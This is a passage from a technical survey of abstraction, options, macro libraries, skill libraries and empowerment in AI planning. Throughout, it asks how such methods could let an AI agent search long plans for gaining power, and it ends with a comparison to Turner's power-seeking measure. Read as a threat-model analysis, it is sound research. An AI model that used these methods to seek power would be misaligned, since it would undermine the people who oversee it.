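The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, and Abel and colleagues found much smaller losses in experiments on five small problems. They used γ = 0.95, for which the greatest possible value is 20 and the bound stops being informative at ε = 0.025. In one problem with 626 states, a taxi carried passengers to their destinations. With ε between 0.02 and 0.025, the abstraction reduced the number of states without any loss of value, although the bound on the loss was at least 16.

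Above 0.025, the taxi's performance fell sharply. Abel and colleagues attribute this to the task's structure, since an agent that cannot tell two crucial situations apart may never complete a delivery and so receives no reward. In the random problem, value declined gradually as they merged more states, because many policies were nearly optimal.

A plan for gaining power may resemble the taxi problem if everything depends on one late success, such as winning an election. According to Cipollone and colleagues' result on sparse rewards, abstraction can also shorten the planning horizon most in such problems. The structure that makes a long plan easier to search may therefore also make a badly chosen abstraction lose more value.

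The experiments cannot show that losses are usually small in large problems, and worst-case losses can be about as large as such theorems allow. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves a similar upper bound on the loss that merging states causes in a single attempt at a task, and shows that the worst-case loss is within a constant factor of that bound.

### Options that start and end with an abstract state

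The theorem applies to an agent that takes the same primitive action in every state it has merged. This rules out very coarse abstractions. If an agent treated a whole room as one state, it would have to move in the same direction from every square and might never reach the door.

In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) avoid this by combining state abstraction with options. Each option can start anywhere in one abstract state and stops as soon as the agent leaves it. In the four-room grid, each room becomes an abstract state, and an option might take the agent out through the east door. The agent chooses an option based only on which room it is in, then uses its exact square to choose each move.

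To measure the quality of an option, Abel and colleagues compare it with the best behaviour in the same room, assuming that the agent acts optimally after leaving. If every room has an option that loses at most ε by this measure from any square, some policy over rooms satisfies

value loss ≤ ε/(1 − γ)

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1 out of 100. This ε measures an option's shortfall, not the difference between merged states, so the limit is not directly comparable with the earlier figure of 20. The formula does not depend on room size, so a very coarse map does no harm if the options are good enough. If the agent lacks a nearly optimal option from even one square, no policy over rooms can be nearly optimal everywhere.

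The limit allows for the agent making a new choice, and losing ε, at every time step. If every option lasts at least 50 steps, the same proof gives ε/(1−γ^50), which is about 2.5ε instead of 100ε. Longer options give the agent fewer chances to choose badly, but ε may be larger because more can go wrong in 50 steps than in one.

Abel and colleagues tested a learning agent on the four-room grid with options computed in advance. The agent found a nearly optimal policy with even the smallest training budget when it had one good option per room, but failed even with a budget 10,000 times larger when its options were chosen at random. Giving the agent more good options per room made its policy worse for the same amount of training, because it had more choices to try.

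They also extend the guarantee to hierarchies with several levels, for example squares, rooms, floors and buildings. It rests on two assumptions:

- The value of any policy changes by at most κ when the agent describes it at the next level down.
- The agent loses at most ℓ when it replaces the best policy at one level with the best it can express at the next level up.

For a hierarchy with n levels, the total loss is then at most n(κ + ℓ), so losses add across levels rather than multiply. This helps with long plans because Knoblock's hierarchies need few levels. If each level adds a loss of 1, the total is at most 3 for a 64-step plan with three levels and 4 for a 256-step plan with four. But κ and ℓ may change between levels, since higher-level abstract states cover more of the world. Abel and colleagues "strongly suspect" that well-chosen abstractions satisfy both assumptions, but do not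 show how to find them.

### When the agent can carry out its abstract plan

Those results show that the agent can express a good policy, but not that planning with an abstract model will find it, since the model may include steps the agent cannot carry out. *Realizable Abstractions* addresses this by comparing each step in the abstract model with what an option can achieve in the detailed one.

Cipollone and colleagues call an abstraction realizable if, for every abstract step, some option does almost as well as the abstract model predicts from every point where the agent can enter the region. The option may collect less reward than predicted, by up to r. It may also be less likely to reach a neighbouring region, or take longer to get there.
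The probability of arrival, discounted by the time taken, accounts for both and may be lower than predicted by up to p.

In one example from Cipollone and colleagues, an agent can enter a region at two places. With γ = 0.95, the exit is 11 steps from one entrance, for a discounted probability of 0.57, and 21 steps from the other, for 0.34. If the abstract model assigns a single value of 0.6 to this abstract step and the tolerance is 0.09, the step is realizable from the first entrance but not from the second. They let the abstract model depend on the previous region as well as the current one, which solves the problem if the entrances lead from different regions, but here both lead from the same one.

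If the model also never underestimates what the agent can achieve, the best abstract policy leads to a nearly optimal one in the detailed model. Let N be the number of abstract states and γ̄ the abstract model's discount factor. In terms of r and p, the guarantee is

value loss ≤ r/(1 − γ) + pN/((1 − γ)(1 − γ̄))

The guarantee does not depend on the number of detailed states, so it can apply even if there are infinitely many. But the errors must be very small. The greatest possible value in the abstract model is 1/(1−γ̄), so even with r at zero, the guarantee is informative only if p is below (1−γ)/N. For ten regions, that limit is 0.001 when γ is 0.99 and 0.0001 when γ is 0.999, so here too a horizon ten times longer requires errors ten times smaller.

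Cipollone and colleagues use these results in a learning algorithm called RARL, which starts with a division of the world into regions and an optimistic abstract model. The first time the agent needs to make a particular move between regions, it learns an option for that move by trial and error. If the option earns less than the model predicted, the algorithm lowers the prediction and plans again. Cipollone and colleagues prove that the amount of experience RARL needs grows only polynomially if the model's transition probabilities are realizable. RARL cannot change the division into regions, so someone has to supply a suitable one.

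### Learning which details an agent needs

Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, work in the opposite direction, starting with a set of options and training a neural network to find a compact description of the state. The description must contain enough information to predict whether each option can start and where it will lead. They prove that an agent can simulate its options accurately in the abstract model if and only if the description meets this requirement.

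A learned description will meet it only approximately. Suppose the model's errors in the transition probabilities for any option add up to at most δ, and its error in the reward is at most ρ. The predicted value of any policy is then wrong by at most

(ρ + γ × V_max × δ)/(1 − γ)

where V_max is the greatest possible value. With no error in the rewards and δ = 0.001, this is about 10 out of 100 for γ = 0.99 and about 999 out of 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

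Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks. In Pinball, the agent saw an image of a ball on a board and had options that moved the ball a fixed distance. In Antmaze, a four-legged robot had to cross a maze. Its position and the state of its body were described by 29 numbers, and it had eight options for walking in different directions. The network learned to keep the ball's position in Pinball, and the robot's position and orientation in Antmaze. It mostly discarded details such as the angles of the robot's joints, which the walking options handle.

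The agent then used the learned model to practise reaching new goals in simulation. In Pinball, it performed about as well as an agent that learned the same task directly with the same options. In Antmaze, it learned faster than DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, which also learn a model of the world. Part of this success came from the options, which people had designed or trained to move the agent in useful directions. An accurate model would have helped much less if the options had suited the task badly.

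### Checking an abstraction without solving the problem

The theorem about optimal action values is hard to use because an agent may have to compute those values to check that they are similar in two states, which means solving the original problem. It could then choose the best action in every state without the abstraction. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman say that exact abstractions often have this flaw, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction". They expected approximate abstractions to require less knowledge, but the three researchers still solved each problem before merging its states, to show how much compression was possible. The good options in the later four-room experiment also came from a planning algorithm that used the full model. Abel (2020), in a blog post also called *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, lists this dependence on prior knowledge as a limitation of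 that work.

An agent can avoid the circularity by comparing the immediate rewards and transition probabilities of two states, which its model already contains. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman also prove a bound on value loss for this case, but the bound grows with the number of detailed states. With 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, it is informative only if ε is below about five in a billion.

*A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) gives a much better limit on the lost value, 2ε/(1−γ), for states within ε of each other in a behavioural distance. The distance reflects both the immediate rewards of actions and where they eventually lead. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.999, the limit is 2 out of 1,000. But calculating the distance can take as much work as solving the problem, because the agent must compare the long-term consequences of actions in many pairs of states.

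Another approach is to accept some uncertainty and measure it. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when a model averages over merged states, its predicted value can be arbitrarily higher or lower than the true one. The planner can instead efficiently calculate a best-case and a worst-case value for each abstract state, and the true value always lies between them. These bounds resemble the optimistic and pessimistic descriptions of Marthi, Russell and Wolfe. The planner can rely on the abstraction when the range between the bounds is narrow, but may need more detail when it is wide.

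An agent can also use an abstraction without checking it. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* considers a learner that assumes untested choices are good until experience shows otherwise. If the learner treats merged states as one, the error in the abstraction adds a limited loss of value. The learner does not need to know the size of the error in advance, but it doesn't find out how much value it is losing.

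Solving the original problem may still be worthwhile if the agent can reuse the abstraction. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge "daunting discovery times" for abstractions based on optimal values, and propose to make up the time on later problems. Their method solves several sample problems and identifies which features of the state matter in each. In new problems, it ignores only the features that were irrelevant in every sample. In the grid example, an agent could learn from small versions that the counter never matters, then ignore it in much larger ones.

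*State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* develops abstractions with guarantees for a whole distribution of tasks. It also identifies a class of abstractions for which an agent can efficiently compute the best member. Any such method depends on the new tasks resembling the old ones. Walsh and colleagues warn that the features an agent has kept may not be enough to find the best policy if it has solved only a few sample problems or if the new problem is unusual.

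## Reusing solved pieces: macro-operators, chunking and skill libraries

An agent that has solved a problem can also keep parts of the solution for later. The simplest part to keep is a sequence of actions that worked, which the planner can then use as a single action. This stored sequence is called a macro-operator, or macro. Unlike an option, a macro in classical planning is a fixed list, so it works only where actions have predictable results.

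*Macro-FF* (Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a hoist that takes a crate off a truck and puts it down. The first action requires a free hoist, and the second requires a hoist holding the crate. The macro "unload and drop" combines them. It requires a free hoist, a crate in the truck and a clear surface, all in the same place. The hoist doesn't need to be holding the crate at the start, because the first action makes the hoist hold it. Afterwards the crate is on the surface and the hoist is free again. The planner replaces the hoist and crate with variables, so the macro works for other hoists and crates. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (2023) explains that a macro in this form looks like any other action, so people can add it to a problem description without changing the planner.

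### Korf's macro tables

Some puzzles are hard because progress on one part undoes progress on another. In Rubik's Cube, a player who has put several pieces in place usually has to move them again to place the next one. A planner that completes subgoals one at a time and never undoes them will get stuck. Heuristics may not help either. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, tested four plausible measures of progress on a small version of the cube, and none correlated positively with the true distance to the solution.

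Korf solved this by storing macros that disturb the finished pieces only temporarily. He illustrates it with the Eight Puzzle, which has eight sliding tiles in a three-by-three frame. The program puts the blank square in place first, then the tiles in numerical order. For each tile and each square where it might be, a table contains a macro that moves the tile to its proper place and leaves the earlier ones where they were. For example, if tile 3 is in the middle of the bottom row, the macro takes twelve moves, pushing tiles 1 and 2 out of place and then bringing them back.

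With a complete table, the program finds the next tile, looks up the macro and applies it, without any search. Thirty-five macros are enough to solve the puzzle from any of the 181,440 possible positions. The average solution has about 40 moves, close to the 38 that people needed in an earlier experiment.

The table is small because a puzzle with n pieces, each of which can be in v situations, needs only about v × n macros, even though it can have v^n states. The full Rubik's Cube has about 4 × 10^19 states, but Korf's table for it has only 238 macros. He estimated that a blind search at a million twists per second would take 700,000 years on average to solve the cube once, while his program learned the whole table in less than 15 minutes.

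It did this with a single search outwards from the solved state. The program looked for two sequences that moved the finished pieces to the same new arrangement. Doing one sequence and then reversing the other brings those pieces back to where they started but may move the rest, which is what a macro has to do. Each sequence is half as long as the macro, so finding a macro of d moves takes about b^(d/2) steps instead of b^d. For the last seven macros, which were too long to find this way, the program joined shorter macros. Korf shows that, when this joining isn't needed, learning a whole table takes about as long as solving one problem by ordinary search with the same subgoals.

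The solutions are usually longer than necessary, though never longer than the number of subgoals times the length of the shortest solution from the hardest position. The more serious limitation is that the method requires what Korf calls operator decomposability, which means that a move's effect on each piece may depend on that piece and those already in place, but not on the others. The Eight Puzzle satisfies this condition if the program records where each tile is, but not if it records which tile is in each square. Politics and business probably don't satisfy it however they are described, because the result of an action depends on many things that the agent has not yet settled.

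### Chunking in Soar

Soar, a general problem-solving program, stores the results of its reasoning as well as sequences of actions. Its knowledge consists of rules that suggest what to do next or compare the options. Sometimes the rules suggest nothing, reject every option or fail to choose between several. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, call this an impasse, and Soar learns from it as follows:

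1. It treats the impasse as a new subgoal. If three moves in a puzzle are tied, for example, it might try each one to see where it leads.
2. This search produces a result, such as a preference for the second move, which ends the impasse.
3. Soar works out which facts the result depended on and stores a new rule, called a chunk. The rule prefers that kind of move whenever those facts hold.

The next time a similar situation comes up, the new rule applies and Soar avoids the impasse. The term "chunking" comes from psychology, where a chunk is a group of items that a person remembers as one. Newell and Rosenbloom had earlier used chunking to explain why people get faster at a task with practice.

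A chunk depends only on the facts that mattered in solving the original problem, so it can apply in the middle of a different task. Laird and colleagues used chunking to learn macros similar to Korf's, and reported that what Soar learned in one situation carried over to others.

Soar can use a new rule immediately. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) contrasts this with ACT-R, another model of human thinking, which has to learn a rule several times before using it. Researchers who wanted Soar to imitate human learning closely had to add the same requirement. Waiting for repetition makes learning slower but probably keeps out some rules that would never be useful again.

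### When a larger library makes search slower

Suppose a planner has four primitive actions and needs a 24-step plan. Flat search covers 4^24, or about 2.8 × 10^14, sequences. If the planner also has twelve useful macros of six steps each, it can reach 24 steps with four choices from 16 options. That leaves 16^4 = 65,536 sequences to search, about four billion times fewer.

Every additional macro reduces the saving. With M macros, the planner searches (4 + M)^4 sequences, which returns to 4^24 when M = 4,092. At that point, the planner has stored almost all of the 4^6 = 4,096 possible six-step sequences.

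This calculation assumes that the planner can build the whole plan from macros. If it has to use primitive actions for part of the plan, it makes more choices, each with 16 alternatives. The table shows how this affects the search with twelve macros.

| Macros in the plan | Primitive actions in the plan | Choices in a row | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 65,536 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6.9 × 10^10 |
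| 2 | 12 | 14 | 7.2 × 10^16 |
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 7.9 × 10^28 |

If the macros cover only half the plan, the search is already 256 times larger than it would be without them.

Stored knowledge also takes time to use, because the planner has to check whether each macro or rule applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, state that this knowledge gives a net benefit only if the total time it saves exceeds the total time spent testing whether it applies. The difficulty of meeting this condition became known as the utility problem.

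Steven Minton studied it with PRODIGY, a planner that learns rules for preferring or rejecting choices. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991) describes the results from Minton's book about the system. PRODIGY estimates each rule's utility as the average search effort it saves minus the effort of using it, and discards rules with negative utility. It typically kept only about 20 per cent of its rules and solved problems two to three times faster with them, which was close to the improvement from hand-written rules. Most of the useful rules came from failed choices and conflicts between goals, not from successes.

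PRODIGY's rules beat macros in two of the three domains that Minton tested. But Zito-Wolf notes that macros are at a disadvantage in PRODIGY, which has to represent each one as a series of separate preferences. Zito-Wolf also points out that good rules should reduce the number of choices at every step, so the speed-up should grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but this was not clear in the data.

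Macros, chunks and PRODIGY's rules are also limited to what the system could already have worked out from its model. A planner can use them to avoid repeating a long search, but not to learn anything new about the world.

### How Macro-FF chose its macros

Macro-FF is a version of a fast planner called FF that learns macros from practice problems. In each domain, it solved between five and ten of these without macros and then filtered the possible macros:

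1. It took each pair of consecutive actions in the solutions that involved a common object.
2. It discarded pairs where the first action made the second impossible or where the second undid the first.
3. It solved each practice problem again with each remaining pair from its solution, and compared how many states it had to expand.
4. It kept the pairs that did better than an imaginary macro that always reduced the number of expanded states by 1 per cent.

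This left between two and seven macros per domain. Macro-FF then filtered the macros again during planning, because the same macro can often apply to many objects. A satellite, for example, could turn towards any of its targets and take a picture. FF estimates the distance to the goal by solving an easier problem, in which actions never make a fact false. Macro-FF used a macro only if all its actions appeared in the solution to that easier problem.

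The system came first in three of the seven domains it entered at the fourth International Planning Competition. In one of these, a communication domain called Optical Telegraph, macros allowed it to solve 12 more of the 48 problems. In another, which involved restoring power to an electricity network, macros made almost no difference, and Botea and colleagues credit part of the success to a faster way of comparing states. In a pipeline domain, the system solved four more problems with macros but failed on three that it had solved without them.

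Botea and colleagues also tried adding macros to the problem description as ordinary actions. In a satellite domain, adding just two macros made the planner take 7.7 times as long per state on average, so it had to examine far fewer states to solve a problem in the same time as before. The competition system handled its macros separately, and its time per state in the same domain rose by only 11 per cent. Botea (2006) reports in *Improving AI Planning and Search with Automatic Abstraction* that macros improved on FF by orders of magnitude in domains where a program could infer the structure.

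### How reach compounds

Macro-FF's macros contained only two actions each, so they could at most halve the number of choices in a plan. A planner can reduce that number further by building new macros out of old ones. Iba's program Maclearn did this in the 1980s for peg solitaire and sliding-tile puzzles. Iba explains in *A Heuristic Approach to the Discovery of Macro-Operators* that the program represented macros and primitive actions in the same way, so a new macro could contain earlier ones.

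If each new procedure combines k procedures from the previous round, a procedure from round n contains k^n primitive actions. With k = 4, procedures from the first four rounds contain 4, 16, 64 and 256 actions. With k = 10, it takes 14 rounds to exceed Russell's estimate of 20 trillion actions in a human life.

The search can grow much more slowly than the length of the plans. Suppose a planner starts with four primitive actions. In each round it examines every sequence of four items from its library and adds the best twelve as new procedures. It examines 4^4 = 256 sequences in the first round, 16^4 = 65,536 in the second, 28^4 = 614,656 in the third and 40^4 = 2,560,000 in the fourth. After these four rounds, or about 3.2 million sequences in total, it can have procedures that are 256 actions long. A flat search for a plan of that length would cover 4^256 sequences, or about 10^154. This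 resembles the saving from adding levels of abstraction, except that the planner builds the levels from the bottom up.

The library lets the planner make much longer plans, but in the fourth round it can assemble at most 2.56 million of those 10^154 plans. The calculation also assumes that the planner can recognise the twelve procedures worth keeping in each round before it knows which ones it will need later. The length of a route to power is therefore a weak obstacle for such a planner, provided the route contains intermediate steps that it can recognise as useful.

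According to Klissarov and colleagues, a programmer with plenty of time and only one task might do best to write in assembly language, which gives precise control of the hardware. But programmers usually accept slower programs in return for ready-made libraries, without which most large projects would be infeasible.

### Choosing a library by compression

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, builds a library of this kind automatically. It writes short programs to solve a set of tasks, such as rearranging lists of numbers or drawing figures, and repeats three stages:

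1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks. A neural network guides the search by predicting which functions each task is likely to need.
2. It looks for pieces that recur in the solutions. It turns a piece into a new library function if doing so shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
3. It trains the network on the solved tasks and on made-up tasks, which it creates by running random programs written with the new library.

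The second stage is a form of compression. Suppose a ten-symbol piece of code appears in five solutions. Storing it in the library takes ten symbols, and replacing it with a one-symbol name saves nine in each solution, or 45 in total. If the piece appears only once, storing it takes ten symbols and saves only nine. This comparison resembles Minton's utility test but measures program length instead of search time. DreamCoder also considers different ways of writing each solution, since two programs can share an idea without sharing any text.

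On the list tasks, DreamCoder learned a function that picks out certain items from a list. It used that function to build one that finds the largest number, used that to build one that finds the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. Written with only the original functions, the sorting program has 32 function calls. Blind search would have taken far longer than the age of the universe to find it, but DreamCoder found it within minutes. In another test, DreamCoder had to rediscover 60 physical laws and mathematical formulas from examples. It first built functions for working with vectors, and after eight rounds it had solved 93 per cent of the tasks.

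Versions of DreamCoder without the library or without the neural network solved fewer new problems. But people chose the tasks, and each set included some easy enough to solve with the original functions. If every task had needed a 32-call program, DreamCoder would have had no early solutions to compress.

### Skill libraries of language-model agents

In 2023 Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and make tools. Voyager had a skill library, a growing store of reusable programs. GPT-4 wrote a program for each task and revised it after errors, and Voyager stored the program once it worked. For a new task, Voyager retrieved the programs whose descriptions seemed most relevant, and the new program could call them. Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as earlier agents. Without the library,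 its progress levelled off in the later stages.

Many newer agents store a skill as a folder. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes the usual format as a short description, instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, gives the model only the descriptions at first and loads the rest of a skill when the model requests it.

Recent comparisons disagree about how much such a library helps. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), a program extracted skills from human-made material. Across seven domains and four models, agents averaged 56.8 per cent with the library and 45.0 per cent without it, and they did better with it in all 28 combinations of domain and model. But two ready-made harnesses raised the score to just over 50 per cent without the library, so better software around the model could close almost half of the gap.

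*Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) found almost no benefit from a skill library. A robot-control agent scored 31.39 with its library and 30.31 when it could neither read skills nor write new ones. The model could apparently derive most of what the agent needed from its instructions and standard tools, which were still available. A library probably helps most with tasks for which the model can't already produce a good procedure.

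A skill library is useful only if the agent can find the right skills in it. *SkillBuffBench* warns that loading the wrong skill can be worse than loading none. It also distinguishes between giving an agent the right skill and making it search a library, and searching is closer to what happens in practice. An experiment that compares hand-picked skills with no skills can't measure how much the agent loses by having to search.

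*Graph-of-Skills* (2026) compared three ways of giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 access to a large skill library. On SkillsBench, a set of varied tasks, the model scored 25.0 with the whole library available and 19.3 when a program selected skills by their similarity to the task. It scored 31.0 with a third method, which also retrieved the skills that the selected ones depend on. These scores are averages of only two runs. Selecting by similarity alone may miss a necessary skill whose description has little in common with the task, such as one for converting a file before analysing it.

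On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, both ways of selecting skills did better than making the whole library available. They also cut the text the model processed from about 1.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 30,000. This is a modern form of the utility problem, in which the burden of a large library is mostly the text the model has to process.

No retrieval method can find a skill that the library doesn't contain. In a preliminary check for *Skill-as-Pseudocode* (2026), an agent attempted ALFWorld tasks with a library of 200 skills, none of them written for that environment. When the agent had to find a tomato in some cabinets, the system retrieved skills for organising files and reading databases. The agent succeeded on 5 per cent of tasks with every method of using the library, no better than without it. *Group of Skills* (2026) similarly warns that a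 library of 2,000 skills from other domains may lack what a particular task requires.

Skills can also go out of date. A script for booking flights may stop working when the airline changes its website, which would also break any larger skill that calls it. But Klissarov and colleagues point out that programmers can update and debug one module without considering the whole program. Correcting the booking script would repair every skill that depends on it, as long as the agent notices the fault and traces it to the right place. Tests in an environment that never changes can't measure how well agents find and repair these faults.

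## Learning skills without a task: empowerment and bottleneck states

DreamCoder could build its library only because people had given it tasks to solve. An agent can also learn skills before it has a task, since some may be useful later, but it needs another way to decide which skills are worth learning. One approach is to favour skills that give the agent more influence over its future state. Another is to look for places, such as doorways, that lie on many different routes. If either approach worked well enough, an agent might learn the large steps of a plan for gaining power without anyone pointing them out.

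### Measuring influence in bits

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future state. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduced it as the information capacity of the channel through which an agent acts on the world. For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead, it is

empowerment(s) = maximum over p(a) of I(a; s′)

Here a is a sequence of n actions, s′ is the state the agent ends up in, and p(a) gives the probability of choosing each sequence. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

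I(a; s′) = H(s′) − H(s′ | a)

H(s′) is an observer's uncertainty, in bits, about where the agent will end up. H(s′ | a) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the agent's actions.

In a deterministic world, the agent's actions determine its final state, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is. In two steps from open space it can reach 13 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only six squares, which gives 2.58 bits. Both positions allow 25 sequences of two actions, but many of them end in the same square, and empowerment depends only on the number of distinct squares.

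Randomness in the outcomes of actions reduces empowerment. If two buttons reliably send a lift to two different floors, the person pressing them has 1 bit of empowerment. If the lift goes to the wrong floor one time in ten, they have about 0.53 bits. If it goes to the wrong floor half the time, they have none, although the lift still visits both floors.

### Learning skills that an observer could tell apart

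Mutual information is symmetric. If an agent's choices determine where it ends up, an observer can also work out the choices from the final state. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, used this to learn options without any outside reward. Their method, known as VIC, repeats four steps:

1. The agent picks an option at random and follows its policy until the option stops.
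2. A second model, called the discriminator, looks at the first and last states and estimates how likely each option is to have produced them.
3. The agent receives a reward of log q − log p, where q is the probability the discriminator gave to the correct option and p is the probability with which the agent picked it.
4. The agent adjusts the option's policy to earn more reward, and the discriminator learns from the correct answer.

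With 30 equally likely options, the reward is log₂ 30, or 4.9 bits, when the discriminator is certain and right, and zero when it does no better than chance. The agent can therefore earn a high average reward only if its options end in different places. On a small grid where random pushes disturbed its movements, the agent learned to reach a different group of squares with each option.

This version was hard to train with neural networks, and it discouraged exploration. When the agent reaches a new place, the discriminator has not yet learned to associate it with any option. If the discriminator gives the correct option a probability of 0.001, the reward is about −5 bits, so the agent learns to avoid new places.

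Gregor and colleagues therefore tried a second version without separate options, in which a network infers each of the agent's actions from the final observation. This network can learn from any experience, including random wandering. On a four-room grid with 25 squares on each side, the agent learned to pass through the doors, and its empowerment over 25 steps was equivalent to about 403 reachable states. In another test, the agent could push three blocks around a 36-square grid, and its empowerment over 15 actions was equivalent to about 1,200 reachable states. It first learned to move around and only later to control the blocks.

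They also compared policies that respond to events against action sequences fixed in advance. When random pushes disturbed the agent on the four-room grid, responsive policies gave it the equivalent of 45.9 reachable states, while fixed sequences gave it only 4.7. Measuring empowerment over fixed sequences, as the original definition does, can therefore greatly underestimate an agent's influence in an unpredictable world.

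*Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN; Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) changes VIC in three ways. First, the agent picks every skill with equal probability. In VIC it picks successful skills more often, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that it soon practised only a handful. Second, the discriminator is applied to every state the agent passes through, so the agent gets feedback more often. Third, the agent earns a bonus for acting as randomly as possible within each skill. A skill with random movements is recognisable only if it stays well away from the states that other skills visit, so the bonus pushes the skills apart.

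Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN on simulated bodies. A two-legged "half cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips, and a four-legged "ant" learned to jump and to walk in curves, though never in a straight line. In several standard tests, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

They then trained a higher-level policy to choose among the skills. The ant had to visit five points in order, with a reward only on reaching each one, and the policy chose a new skill every 100 steps. It learned this task better than three methods without a hierarchy. It did better still when they gave the discriminator only the position of the ant's centre of mass, a choice that relied on knowing in advance that location mattered.

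### Looking further ahead

These skills cover short periods, but a plan for gaining power may take years, and empowerment usually gets harder to calculate as the horizon grows. On the open grid, an agent can choose from almost ten million sequences of ten actions, which lead to only 221 different squares. A program can count those squares when the world is small and deterministic, but an exact calculation in a large or unpredictable world has to consider all the states the agent might pass through and all the actions it might take.

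The discriminator avoids that calculation, but *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) identifies two further problems. At the start of training, all the skills visit mostly the same states, so the reward does little to separate them. It is also hard for reinforcement learning to determine which early action caused a much later result.

The paper's method replaces the discriminator with goals. The agent practises reaching points inside and just outside a box around its present position. The method then enlarges, shrinks or moves the box so that it covers the points the agent can reliably reach. Once the agent has learned to reach these points, a second level of skills uses the points in the first box as its actions, and a third level uses the points in the second box. If each level makes ten choices, three levels cover 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 primitive actions, but no policy has to learn a sequence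 longer than ten.

In the largest test, an ant agent with four levels learned to reach goals across a field of 800 by 800 units, compared with 4 by 4 in the DIAYN experiments. Some goals were more than 13 minutes' walk away. Agents with more levels consistently did better than agents with fewer. However, the designers had limited the goals to the position of the ant's body, so the ant never had to discover what was worth controlling.

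The method also needs a simulator or some other model of how the world responds. It works badly in a maze because the box cannot grow across areas that the agent can't reach. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) addresses the first limitation with a way to measure empowerment without a simulator. The second limitation is more serious for social or economic goals, where the outcomes an agent can achieve are unlikely to form a box.

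### Doorways and other bottlenecks

In the other approach, the agent searches a map of the possible states for bottlenecks, which are small sets of states it must pass through to reach a much larger set. A doorway between two rooms is a bottleneck, and so is picking up the key to the next level of a video game. The agent then learns an option for reaching each bottleneck it finds.

Klissarov and colleagues describe three ways to find bottlenecks:

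- Compare successful and unsuccessful attempts at a task, and choose states that appear mainly in the successful ones.
- Find the cheapest way to cut the map in two, so that no route leads from the start to the goal. The states at the cut are the bottlenecks.
- Calculate each state's betweenness. For every pair of other states, this measure takes the share of shortest routes that pass through the state, and then it adds up the shares.

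Suppose two rooms, each five squares by five, are connected by a single doorway square. Every route from one room to the other passes through the doorway, so its betweenness is 25 × 25 = 625, one for each pair of squares in different rooms. The corner squares farthest from the doorway each have a betweenness of less than 3.

Empowerment also favours the doorway, but only if the agent looks far enough ahead. In one step, an agent in the doorway can reach 3 squares (including its own), while an agent in the middle of a room can reach 5. In two steps, the numbers are 9 and 13. In seven steps, the agent in the doorway can reach all 51 squares and the other agent only 40. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore prefer the middle of the room if it looked two steps ahead and the doorway if it looked seven steps ahead.

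DIAYN can also find bottlenecks. Eysenbach and colleagues show that on a simple grid the best skills divide the squares evenly. Random movement near a border could carry the agent into another skill's squares, so the method favors short borders, and the shortest border between two rooms is the doorway.

Bottlenecks depend on the layout of the world and not on the reward, so an option for reaching one can help with many tasks. But the first method in the list requires the agent to have solved the task already, and the other two usually need an explicit map of the states, which is infeasible for a world with a trillion states. Spectral methods avoid needing the map by training a neural network to estimate how the states are connected, and researchers have used them to find options in Atari games. Klissarov and colleagues add that, with some exceptions, researchers do not understand well how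 aiming for bottlenecks helps an agent earn more reward or plan faster.

### Empowerment and Turner's measure of power

Turner's formula for power averages the value an agent could obtain from a state over the goals it might have. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he writes that this measure "seems better" than empowerment. A simple case shows how they differ. Suppose an agent chooses once among k outcomes and keeps that outcome forever, and each possible goal gives every outcome a random reward between 0 and 1. Empowerment is then log₂ k, while Turner's formula gives the average reward of the best outcome, which is k/(k + 1).

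| Outcomes to choose from | Empowerment in bits | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.999 |

Empowerment increases by one bit each time the number of outcomes an agent can choose from doubles. Power levels off as the number of outcomes grows, because an agent with 16 to choose from can usually get one it likes almost as much as the best possible outcome.

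Turner's measure can also account for how much the outcomes matter. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, point out that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Empowerment would rank the poor offers higher because there are more of them. Thorstad's sheep-counting objection also applies to empowerment, since 1,024 harmless states would provide ten bits of it. A modeller using Turner's measure can remove this advantage by assuming that every goal gives those states the same reward, while one using empowerment would have to merge them into one state.

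Like Turner's measure, empowerment ignores the difficulty of finding a plan, so it also counts a locked safe as open to someone who doesn't know the combination. The skill-learning methods are more realistic. Gregor and colleagues argue that a possible action is of no use to an agent that cannot learn how to do it. Their estimate covers only what the agent has learned to do, which makes it more relevant to a bounded planner.

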